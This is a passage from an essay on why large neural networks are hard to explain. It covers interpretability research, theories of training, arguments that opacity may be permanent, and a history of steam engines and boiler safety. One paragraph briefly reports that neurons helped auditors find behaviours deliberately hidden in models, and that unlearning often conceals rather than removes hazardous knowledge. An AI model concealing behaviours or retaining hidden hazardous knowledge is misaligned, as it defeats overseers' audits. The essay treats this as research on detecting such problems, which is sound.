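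The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron. So researchers trained second networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to rewrite a model's internal activity as a much longer list of "features", few of which are active at once. A feature might respond only to mentions of Texas, for example. These second networks were poor substitutes for the activity they described. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best available into a language model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

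In 2025 the AI company Anthropic used features of this kind to trace how its Claude models reached particular answers. Its researchers recorded which features were active on a prompt and how strongly each influenced the others, then drew the result as a graph. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that when they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento.

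This passes the test of predicting the effect of a change, and it rules out the possibility that the model had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin without using Texas. But the accompanying paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports that the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even this does not amount to explaining a quarter of what the model does, since the prompts were short and the researchers chose them. Understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and the graph could contain artefacts of the method.

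A feature's label can also mislead. In May 2026, researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, described a prompt asking for the colour of grass that activated two features. Both responded to the word "green" and promoted green-related words, so researchers would normally label them similarly. Yet the two features affected the model's behaviour differently, and no one could have predicted which feature had which effect from the labels alone.

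### The return to single neurons

By late 2026 several researchers had concluded that the field gave up too early on interpreting individual neurons. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for why neurons were hard to interpret in InceptionV1, the image network used in much of the early work. He had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. He now blames weak tools and the network's architecture, which overloaded its last layers. With ordinary architectural improvements and no change in the network's size or training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

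For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately and calls them its two poles. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Some apparently unrelated jobs have a shared history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

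In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The later figure of 90% comes from a different model and a different standard. Cammarata says the number depends on where researchers set the threshold for weak activity and on what they count as one thing. He treats the essay as a working hypothesis, and the 90% does not measure the share of a language model that people can explain.

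His colleagues at Goodfire tested the idea in ways that depend less on judgement. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of its many subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in those subnetworks raised the model's loss by just 2.9%. They then had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and write a short description of each. A separate model, given only a neuron's description, could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

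In a harder test, they removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activity with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that they judged repairable. The descriptions also let them write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. These are predictions about new inputs and about changes to parts, so they are better evidence than a plausible label. The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it is presumably easier to tell a passage about Colorado from random text than from a passage about Wyoming. Tigges and colleagues also report that their descriptions are less precise for weaker activity.

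Anthropic published similar work on 23 November 2026. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in an open Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the output. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

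Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

That last finding points to the main weakness of the case for neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary models, though only 1.4-fold in one. The 92.2% figure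 for the model that Goodfire studied left out a subnetwork that is always switched on. With that subnetwork included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

These measurements do not contradict Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But they show that confirming the claim would still leave much of the network unexplained. Even if all 286,000 neurons had accurate labels, a list of their contributions to a single word would only restate the calculation in more readable terms than the weights. An engineer would also need to know which combinations matter and why, as Nanda and colleagues did when they replaced 433 neurons with a few lines of trigonometry.

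It is also hard to know how much activity the new tools miss. Shone and Dunlap read neurons' outputs with the J-lens, an Anthropic technique that translates a model's internal activity into words. Viswanath, an interpretability researcher, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the J-lens accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. Viswanath's experiments on a Llama model suggest that activity the J-lens misses also affects behaviour, so researchers cannot dismiss it as noise.

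### Full explanations and useful interventions

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether they need to close this gap. Simon and colleagues describe a recent split between an "ambitious" camp, which hopes for a full scientific theory of what networks do, and a "pragmatic" camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions for particular problems.

Neel Nanda, who reverse-engineered the modular addition network, now argues for much of the pragmatic position. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect one thing, such as a harmful request. It can work well even if no one knows how the model uses the information. Nanda wants a portfolio of such methods, each adding some confidence that a system is safe.

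Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output to a model steered its behaviour about as well as methods that need training. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had deliberately hidden in models. Most of the methods they tested for making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which an ordinary test of the model's answers could easily have missed.

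The argument for aiming beyond targeted tools is that they work only on problems someone thought to target. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a forum post about Goodfire's results by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters, revisits an influential 2021 paper on transformers. That paper expressed the hope that reverse engineering would help people anticipate safety problems, including problems in models not yet built. A description of how a neuron behaves on a sample of ordinary text is weak evidence about how it will behave in an unusual situation, where people would most want a warning.

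The pragmatists seem right about what is achievable now, and a company that has to release a model next month cannot wait for a theory. But successfully steering a model shows only that one part of it has a certain effect. Only the ambitious programme, if it succeeded, would explain in a principled way why a language model works.

### Networks that mathematicians can solve

Learning mechanics is the search for general laws of training, largely without regard to what individual neurons do. The name dates from April 2026, but the work began years earlier.

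Some of this work studies networks simple enough to solve exactly. One kind is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. It can compute only weighted sums of its inputs, but its training is still complicated because the weights in each layer affect how the weights in the other layers change.

The smallest case is the earlier network that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. Suppose the right multiplier, which measures how strongly the input and output are related in the data, is s. Let the loss be (s − ab)²/2, start both weights at the same small positive value, and write u for ab. With very small steps, gradient descent then obeys

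du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where t is training time. Progress is slow while u is small, speeds up, and levels off as u approaches s. From a start of u = 0.01, the network is halfway to its goal after about 2.3 units of time if s = 1, but after only 1.3 if s = 2. It learns the stronger relationship first.

Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, under suitable assumptions about the data and the starting weights, the training of a whole deep linear network can be described by separate equations of this sort, one for each independent pattern in the data. The network learns the patterns one after another, strongest first. Simon and colleagues note that ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complex ones in a similar way. The 2014 result gives a principled explanation of the order of learning in deep linear networks, but the proof does not automatically carry over to other networks.

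Another approach keeps the nonlinear functions but assumes that each weight moves only slightly, so the output changes in proportion to the changes in the weights. Mathematicians can then solve the equations for training exactly in some cases and predict the error on new examples from the architecture and the data. Extremely wide networks behave this way if their starting weights have a certain scale. But the hidden layers of such a network barely change during training, so it does not learn new features, which are a large part of why ordinary networks succeed. Researchers have solved several special cases in which features change, including some modular arithmetic tasks, but Simon and colleagues say that no unified framework has emerged.

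### Laws without a derivation

Other laws come from measurement. A neural scaling law says how a network's loss on test data falls as engineers add data, computing power or weights. In its simplest form,

L = A · N^(−α)

where L is the loss, N is the amount of data (or of one of the other two), and A and α are constants that researchers find by experiment. Engineers can fit the curve to small networks and estimate the loss of one they have not yet built.

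Halving the loss would take about 1,000 times as much data if the exponent α were 0.1, but only 32 times as much if it were 0.2. Yet nobody can reliably calculate the exponent in advance from the data and architecture of a realistic network. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, most of them based on some structure in the data, and mention recent progress. They regard predicting exponents from first principles as the decisive test of any theory of scaling.

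A scaling law predicts very well but explains little. Simon and colleagues are not discouraged by this, because many physical laws started the same way. Engineers could use Hooke's law to build scales long before anyone knew why springs obey it.

Theorists have got further in at least one case. Researchers call the steepest curvature of the loss the sharpness. During full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training data, the sharpness usually rises and then hovers near 2/η, where η is the step size. A bowl-shaped loss, sx²/2, where s is the sharpness, shows why the value is 2/η. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηs. If η = 0.1, then 2/η is 20. At a sharpness of 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so x swings from side to side but moves closer to the bottom, while at 21 the multiplier is −1.1 and the swings grow.

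In a real network, the growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness. Theorists have turned this into quantitative predictions that closely match experiments. But they still have no quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

### Carrying a learning rate to a wider network

The most practical result in learning mechanics concerns the learning rate, η. If it is too small, training takes too long, and if it is too large, training becomes unstable. Engineers normally find a good value by trial and error, which is very expensive for a large model. They would prefer to find it on a small model and reuse it on the large one, but under the usual settings the best learning rate falls as networks get wider.

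A simplified output layer shows why. Suppose n hidden units each output a value of 1, and one training step raises each of their outgoing weights by η. The network's output then rises by nη, so the same learning rate has a hundred times the effect with 10,000 units as with 100. Dividing this layer's learning rate by n removes the difference.

Other layers and the starting weights need their own corrections. Each learning rate is set to η₀ · n^c, where n is the width, and the theory gives the exponent c for each part of the network. Almost every choice of exponents makes training either diverge or have no effect as the width grows. Only some of the remaining choices let the hidden layers learn new features, and these settings are called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. In 2022, Yang and colleagues tested μP on transformers of different widths and found that the best value of η₀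 stayed nearly constant, so engineers could tune it on a narrow network and use it on a wide one.

This is much better knowledge than a list of learning rates that happened to work. Engineers can use it to predict what will happen when the width changes, even in networks that nobody has trained, and it explains why. However, the mathematics describes networks as their width approaches infinity, and it does not fully explain why the rule works so well at the widths people use. A rough calculation like the one above also gives part of the rule, so it is debatable how much credit the larger theory deserves.

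Learning mechanics still has many gaps. For example, theorists do not know why some training methods consistently beat plain gradient descent on language models, and they have no agreed mathematical definition of a feature. Simon and colleagues expect solutions to their list of open problems within a decade, but accept that working up to large language models from first principles will take a long time.

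### Which questions each programme answers

It was useful to ask three questions about the kitchen scale: what events produced a reading, why that arrangement of parts can weigh things, and why it keeps working in real kitchens. Mechanistic interpretability mainly addresses the first two. It answers both almost completely for networks trained on modular addition. For a language model, circuit tracing describes some of the events behind some answers, and the work on neurons identifies what many of the parts do. Researchers still largely don't know why hundreds of thousands of those parts together produce good answers.

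Learning mechanics tries to explain why a training procedure with no built-in knowledge of the task produces an arrangement that works. The kitchen scale did not raise this question, because a designer chose its parts. So far the field has good answers for simplified networks and useful rules for real ones, but it cannot explain why a model answered "Austin".

Both programmes explain least about why a model keeps working in use. The modular addition network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so the question hardly arises. A scaling law can predict how well a language model will do on text like its training data, but people constantly give such models requests unlike that text. Whether the model performs well on them depends partly on which patterns in language and the world still hold in new situations.

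## Whether the opacity could be permanent

Researchers cannot yet explain most of what a large language model does, though they may just need more time. A stronger claim is that people will never have a principled explanation for some of it, either because none exists or because they could never find or grasp it. In the second case, networks would be essentially opaque to people in Humphreys's sense. Stein and Raidl hold a similar view, that some sources of learning opacity are irreducible. The four main arguments for permanent opacity rely on different obstacles, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

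### Most objects have no short description

People can only use an explanation if it is reasonably short, and counting shows that most objects have no short description. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, strings of 20 binary digits (bits). In any binary code, there are only 1,023 possible descriptions shorter than ten bits (one with no bits, two with one bit, four with two bits, and so on up to 512 with nine bits). Each can identify at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a description that short.

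The same holds for strings of any length n above ten. There are 2^n such strings but only 2^(n−10) − 1 descriptions shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 of the strings can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

A computer stores a network's weights as a string of bits, which suggests this argument:

1. A principled explanation of a network requires a description much shorter than the list of its weights.
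2. Almost no strings of bits have a much shorter description.
3. Therefore, trained networks almost certainly have no principled explanation.

The conclusion does not follow, because the count treats all strings as equally likely and training does not pick weights at random. Almost every possible string of a million letters is gibberish, but the text of a library book is unlikely to be. The network that adds modulo 113 is an extreme case. A computer could regenerate every weight from the network's training program, which would fit on a few pages, including the rule for generating the random starting weights.

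Those pages would not explain how the network adds, just as a recipe does not explain why mayonnaise holds together. But an explanation could exist even if the weights had no short description. The molecules of a gas are disordered, yet a short formula gives its pressure. An explanation has to describe only what matters to the network's success, and many of the bits in its weights may not matter, since engineers can often round the weights quite coarsely without spoiling the network's performance.

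The argument is sound for arbitrary facts that a network has memorised. A million random ten-digit telephone numbers contain about 33 million bits of information, and no theory could describe them more briefly.

It would also be very hard to show that a particular network has no short description. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that no fixed and consistent set of axioms can prove this of any particular string beyond a certain length. Decades of failed attempts to explain a network would be evidence that it has no explanation, but not proof.

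### Processes that happen to work

A cook can use Hooke's law to predict a scale's reading without simulating the spring. Some processes seem to allow no such shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he proposed that training typically finds processes of this kind that happen to give the right results.

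Wolfram based this on models much simpler than neural networks. One is a grid of black and white cells that a computer fills in row by row. Each cell's colour depends on nearby cells in the row above, according to one of two simple rules, and the choice of rule can differ from cell to cell. These choices correspond to the weights in a neural network. To train the grid, he switched the rule at one randomly chosen cell at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

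In one task, the pattern that grew from a single black cell had to last exactly 30 rows and then die out. One run achieved this after 1,705 attempted changes, 780 of which contributed to the final grid. In another task, 50,000 attempted changes produced a grid that came close to calculating a function with sudden jumps.

Wolfram could watch every cell in these grids but could not identify a mechanism. Different runs gave different solutions, most of them complicated. For a pattern that had to last 50 rows, he could design a simple solution by putting a single copy of the second rule in the right place, but random changes usually did not find it. The readable grids he built by hand for some logical functions were considerably larger than the ones training found.

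His argument is roughly this:

1. Training keeps whatever gives good results, whether or not people can understand it.
2. Most processes that give good results on such tasks are computationally irreducible.
3. People can run an irreducible process but cannot summarise why it works.
4. Therefore, trained networks in general have no high-level explanation.

The second premise is the weakest. Wolfram bases it largely on how complicated the grids look, and he expects them to be irreducible but doesn't prove it. The weights of the modular addition network also look like a mess, yet researchers found a method in them that people can describe. How a system is trained may matter too. When Wolfram started from a uniform grid and always made the most helpful single change, he got a solution to the pattern-length task that he calls very "mechanical", though the same approach got stuck on the function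 with jumps.

Wolfram compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The wall's pattern has no deeper explanation than which stones happened to be there. But a mason can use gravity and friction to explain why the wall stands up without explaining the position of every stone. Similarly, there might be a general explanation of why a network succeeds even if many of its details are accidents.

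Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system has "pockets of computational reducibility", where simple laws hold. He notes that large learned systems often show smooth training curves, but doubts that such regularities will reveal how the systems process information. Simon and colleagues are more hopeful about such laws, which describe averages over many parts. They expect their theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, so Wolfram's small grids may be a poor guide to large networks. His doubt is harder to dismiss for a language model's individual answers, because a scaling law can predict the model's average loss without explaining any particular answer.

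### The cost of finding an explanation

An explanation could exist and still take too long to find. Computer scientists usually call a problem feasible if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such a method for NP-complete problems, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* to compare how hard different models are to explain. They imagined a journal whose software rejects a paper, and an author who wants to know why. The author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or for the smallest set of its features that guarantees rejection whatever its other features are. The author could also ask how many of the possible papers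 with certain features the software would accept.

| Question | Decision diagrams, including trees | A single unit | A network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Feasible | Feasible | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of features that guarantees the decision | NP-complete | Feasible | Probably harder than NP-complete |
| Number of accepted cases with given features | Feasible | Probably harder than NP-complete | Probably harder than NP-complete |

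The network is never easier than the other two, but some questions can be hard to answer even about a single unit. Relaxing the question may not help much. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues considered sets of inputs that determine the output with a given probability rather than with certainty. They proved that finding the smallest such set is generally infeasible, and that no polynomial-time method can even come reasonably close to it unless P = NP.

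Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for circuits, which are groups of connected neurons inside a network. They asked whether a given network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. This problem is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. Keeping the network shallow does not remove the difficulty. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a good approximation to the smallest circuit under any of the five standards they tried.

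An argument for permanent opacity could build on these results:

1. Unless P = NP, no feasible method finds the smallest matching circuit in every network.
2. To explain a network, researchers have to find such a circuit.
3. Therefore, unless P = NP, no feasible method can explain every network.

Even if this conclusion is true, it does not imply that any particular network will stay unexplained. The proofs concern the worst cases, and trained networks may not be among them. SAT is also NP-complete, yet SAT solvers routinely handle very large practical cases. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate some of their single-input problems into SAT and use those solvers, but caution that the evidence so far does not suggest that real networks have a structure that makes circuits easy to find.

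The second premise is also doubtful. Nanda and colleagues explained how a network performs modular addition without finding the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues proved that some more modest searches are feasible. For example, a computer can efficiently find a circuit that matches the network on one input, along with at least one neuron whose removal breaks the match, though the circuit may also contain neurons it does not need.

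In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) measured what stronger guarantees require in practice. A circuit that matches a network on sample images may stop matching if the images change slightly, so they used software that can prove statements about every image within a small range of the samples.

| Images | Ordinary search: time | Circuits that held up | Search with proofs: time | Circuits that held up |
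|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 seconds | 46.5% | About 50 minutes | 100% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 seconds | 19.2% | About 10 minutes | 100% |

The proven circuits were only slightly larger than the others. A guarantee was possible for these small networks, but it took a lot of computation. The same software cannot yet handle the largest models, and nobody knows how large a model improved versions will be able to handle.

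Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, required anyone who claims to understand a circuit to find the smallest set of changes that would make it behave in a desired way, without trying every possibility. Under certain assumptions, they proved that no algorithm can do this for every system, however long it runs, though they also described systems for which it can be done. For a network with finitely many possible inputs and a fixed number of steps, a computer could in principle answer any question about its behaviour by trying every case, so the obstacle is the time this would take.

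### Several explanations for one network

Researchers might also find too many explanations. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has six parts, which output

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂, 0

where ⊕ means "exclusive or". The network combines all six outputs with the same operation. Equal values cancel, so the final output is always x₂. The first part gives the right output by itself. The second and fourth parts also do so together, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. The two circuits have no parts in common and calculate the answer differently.

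The argument from cases like this runs:

1. To explain how a network works, researchers have to identify the mechanism it uses.
2. Several incompatible accounts of the mechanism can fit the evidence equally well.
3. In that case, the evidence cannot show which account is right.
4. Therefore, how the network works could remain unknown for good.

In 2025 Méloux and colleagues tested the second premise on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and a single circuit could have several interpretations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a 2026 paper, calls circuits that reproduce a behaviour "generically non-unique".

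In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for something similar in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a run on the first step alone, where the answer is France. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the correct one. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

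Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The smallest subset that changed the model's preference had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz treats the link with confidence as exploratory, having chosen the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Part of the effect may be disruption, since values from unrelated questions weakened the right answer too.

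These subsets need not be rival explanations. If a motion passes by 51 votes to 49, any two of its supporters could have defeated it by changing sides, so many separate pairs could have changed the result. If all 100 people vote for it, 51 would have to change sides, and there cannot be two separate groups of 51. In both cases, one explanation, that the votes add up, covers every group. Yavuz's neurons behaved somewhat like this. The sum of their individual effects, with some scaling, accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation among subsets.

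Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give a similar reply on a larger scale. They gave five language models a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. For each model, they ran an automated circuit search three times on each of five sets of tokens, which differed mainly in how common the tokens were. The 75 resulting circuits differed in structure, but connections found with one set of tokens usually also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the token sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the search had found different versions of the same computation.

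*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the circuits it compared were not functionally interchangeable. Choosing the simplest explanation is not always possible. Méloux and colleagues describe a model with two equally small explanations that are mirror images of each other, so neither is simpler.

Researchers have an advantage over historians, for example, because they can change any part of a network and run it again. In the six-part network, if only the first part mattered, removing the second would have no effect, but removing it changes the output to x₁ ⊕ x₂. If only the second and fourth parts mattered, removing the first would have no effect, but removing it makes the output always 0. The full account, in which equal values cancel, predicts both results.

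If two accounts of a network disagree about the effect of some change, researchers can make the change and see which is right. Accounts that agree about every possible change can each serve as a principled explanation. Someone who believes that the network implements one true algorithm might still want to know which account describes it, but the answer would not change any prediction. In practice, nobody can test every change to a large model, so several accounts could survive for a long time.

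### Regularities that have no simple theory

The opacity might also be permanent because some phenomena are too complicated for a short theory. The philosopher David Weinberger has suggested that machine learning could help people make use of natural phenomena for which no theory exists. Suppose the risk of a disease depends on 10,000 genetic and environmental factors, many of which change one another's effects. A network might predict the disease well even though any theory short enough for a person to learn would predict it badly. Part of the explanation of the network's success would then be a description of how these factors interact, which would be too long for a person to learn.

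This could be true of some phenomena, but it is hard to establish, since there may be a simple theory that no one yet has the right concept to formulate. It may also be only partly true. A network that predicts the disease in new patients must rely on something they share with earlier ones, so there is a regularity to describe, and a short theory might capture much of it but leave a long list of exceptions. People could also understand how the network combines the 10,000 factors without having a simple theory of why those factors cause the disease.

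### Explanations that only machines could grasp

The explanation of how a network works might be too long or too strange for people to understand, but not for an AI system. Suppose the explanation filled five million pages. At 100 pages a day, one person would need about 137 years to read it. A thousand people could divide it up and read it in 50 days, but perhaps none of them would see how the parts fit together.

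Humphreys came close to predicting this. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, interprets him as saying that computational tools can represent the world in their own way, which people cannot always translate into human terms. Ratti thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic about science, because scientists can keep meaningful control over other parts of machine learning. That is a good reply to the worry that people will lose control of science, but controlling the data and the tests does not let people translate what a network has learned.

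Researchers in mechanistic interpretability generally hope that what networks learn can be translated into terms people understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. They also argue that the field can succeed only if a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true. AI systems may help with the translation, as they already do by writing descriptions of neurons for people to read.

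Greater intelligence would not remove every obstacle. If a system has no short description, neither a person nor a machine can find one, and the hardness results apply to any ordinary computer program, including an AI system. An explanation that only machines could grasp would have to exist, be feasible for a machine to find, and be impossible for people to follow.

People could still get evidence that an AI system had such an explanation. They could ask it to predict the effects of thousands of changes to a network, using far less computing power than running the altered networks would take, and then make the changes and check. If the predictions were consistently right, the AI system would probably have found something more general than a replay of every step. The network would remain explanatorily opaque to people, though not to the AI system, but people would have good reason to think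 an explanation existed.

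## Technologies that worked before their causes were known

Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still disagree about how anaesthetics make people unconscious.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr calls the knowledge of why a technique works its epistemic base. Mokyr (2007) argues in *The European Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution, and Modern Economic Growth* that these bases were very narrow before about 1750. Europeans had "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy, farming without soil science". They could invent things by trial and error, but improving an invention was slow and expensive, partly because they could not tell in advance which changes would be useless.

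Mokyr's epistemic base can include scientific theories, but also catalogues of regularities that people could rely on without understanding them, so a base can be wider or narrower. Widening it does not always help immediately. In 1786 three French scientists worked out the chemistry of steel. Steelmakers got no immediate benefit from it, though Mokyr thinks later progress would have been hard without it.

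### Steam engines and the limit on their efficiency

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley, in the English Midlands. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed it. This left a partial vacuum, so the atmosphere pushed the piston down. The piston pulled on one end of a rocking beam, and the other end lifted the pump rods.

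Engineers understood much of how early steam engines worked. Experimenters had measured atmospheric pressure in the seventeenth century, and anyone could calculate from their figures that air presses on a piston half a metre across with the weight of about two tonnes. Engineers knew that steam shrinks when it condenses, and they sealed the piston with leather and a layer of water to keep air from leaking in. In 1718 Henry Beighton published a table of the cylinder sizes needed to raise between 48 and 440 hogsheads of water an hour from depths of 15 to 100 yards. Mokyr points out that engineers used such tables widely long before scientists formulated the laws of thermodynamics.

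Newcomen's engine wasted most of its fuel. James Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, found one reason while repairing a model of it in the winter of 1763–64. The cold water that condensed the steam also cooled the cylinder, so much of the next load of steam only warmed the metal again. Watt measured the heat and found that steam could bring about six times its own weight of cold water to the boil. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot. Engines with this condenser needed roughly a third as much coal as ordinary Newcomen engines, or less.

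Nobody knew how much further such improvements could go. As far as anyone could tell, a perfect engine might need half as much coal as Watt's, or almost none, and hot air or alcohol vapour might work better than steam.

Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, argued in 1824 that an engine does work only when heat passes from something hot to something colder, and that the most work it can do depends only on the two temperatures. Carnot wrongly thought of heat as a fluid that flowed through the engine without being used up. In the 1840s James Joule's experiments showed that work can turn into heat at a fixed rate, and Rudolf Clausius (1850) and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin (1851), rebuilt Carnot's argument without the fluid.

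The rebuilt argument starts with a reversible engine, one that could run backwards without loss. Suppose it takes in 100 units of heat, does 20 units of work and releases the other 80 units at the cold end. Now suppose a better engine gets 30 units of work from the same 100 units of heat and releases 70. The better engine could use 20 of its 30 units of work to drive the reversible engine backwards, which would take 80 units of heat from the cold end and return 100 to the hot source. The hot source would be unchanged. The cold end would have gained 70 units and lost 80, so the two engines together would have done 10 units of work just by cooling the cold end. With such a pair of engines, a ship could cross the ocean on heat drawn from seawater. Thomson took it to be a law of nature that this is impossible, so no engine can be better than a reversible one.

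The limit on the share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − T_c/T_h

where T_h and T_c are the temperatures of the hot and cold ends, counted from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 kelvin), the limit is about 19%. With steam at 180 °C it is about 33%.

Newcomen's engines turned about 1% of the heat from their coal into work, and Watt's early engines a few per cent. Most of the waste therefore came from faults that engineers could find by careful measurement, and knowing the theoretical limit on efficiency probably wouldn't have helped Watt much. The limit mattered more to later engineers. Engineers at Cornish mines had already found that high-pressure steam saved coal, and Carnot's theory explained the saving by the steam's higher temperature. The theory also showed that using another fluid would not raise the limit, as some had hoped.

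Thermodynamics let engineers reason about machines that did not exist yet. In 1852 Thomson proposed running a heat engine in reverse to warm buildings, as heat pumps do today. Rudolf Diesel based his engine design in the 1890s on Carnot's ideal engine, though he had to depart from it to get one that ran. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* treats thermodynamics as perhaps the best example of a fundamental theory that grew out of practical tinkering.

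### Boiler explosions

High-pressure steam also burst boilers. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, recounts an explosion on a steam packet at Norwich in 1817 that killed ten people. A parliamentary committee then recommended safety valves, pressure tests before use, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. Hoogland tells the story in arguing for a theory of deep learning, but the committee made its recommendations without Carnot's book, which appeared seven years later.

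They depended on the strength of materials. The steam in a cylindrical boiler pulls its plates apart with a stress of about

p·r/t

where p is the pressure of the steam above that of the outside air, r is the boiler's radius and t is the thickness of the plate. If rust eats away half the plate, the stress doubles. The same pressure is also twice as hard on a boiler twice as wide.

In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, with money from the US government, burst boilers on purpose and measured how heat weakens iron. The experiments counted against a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. They pointed to more ordinary causes of explosions, such as excess pressure and plates that overheated when the water ran low. Under a US law of 1852, inspectors tested steamboat boilers by filling them with water at more than their working pressure.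 In Britain, boiler owners in Manchester set up their own inspection scheme a few years later.

Experiment and inspection made boilers much safer, but engineers also had a fairly good explanation of why boilers burst, though they could not yet explain the limits on engines. Inspectors could use a cold-water test to learn something about how a boiler would hold steam only because a plate responds to pressure whatever produces it.

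### Which date explains aspirin

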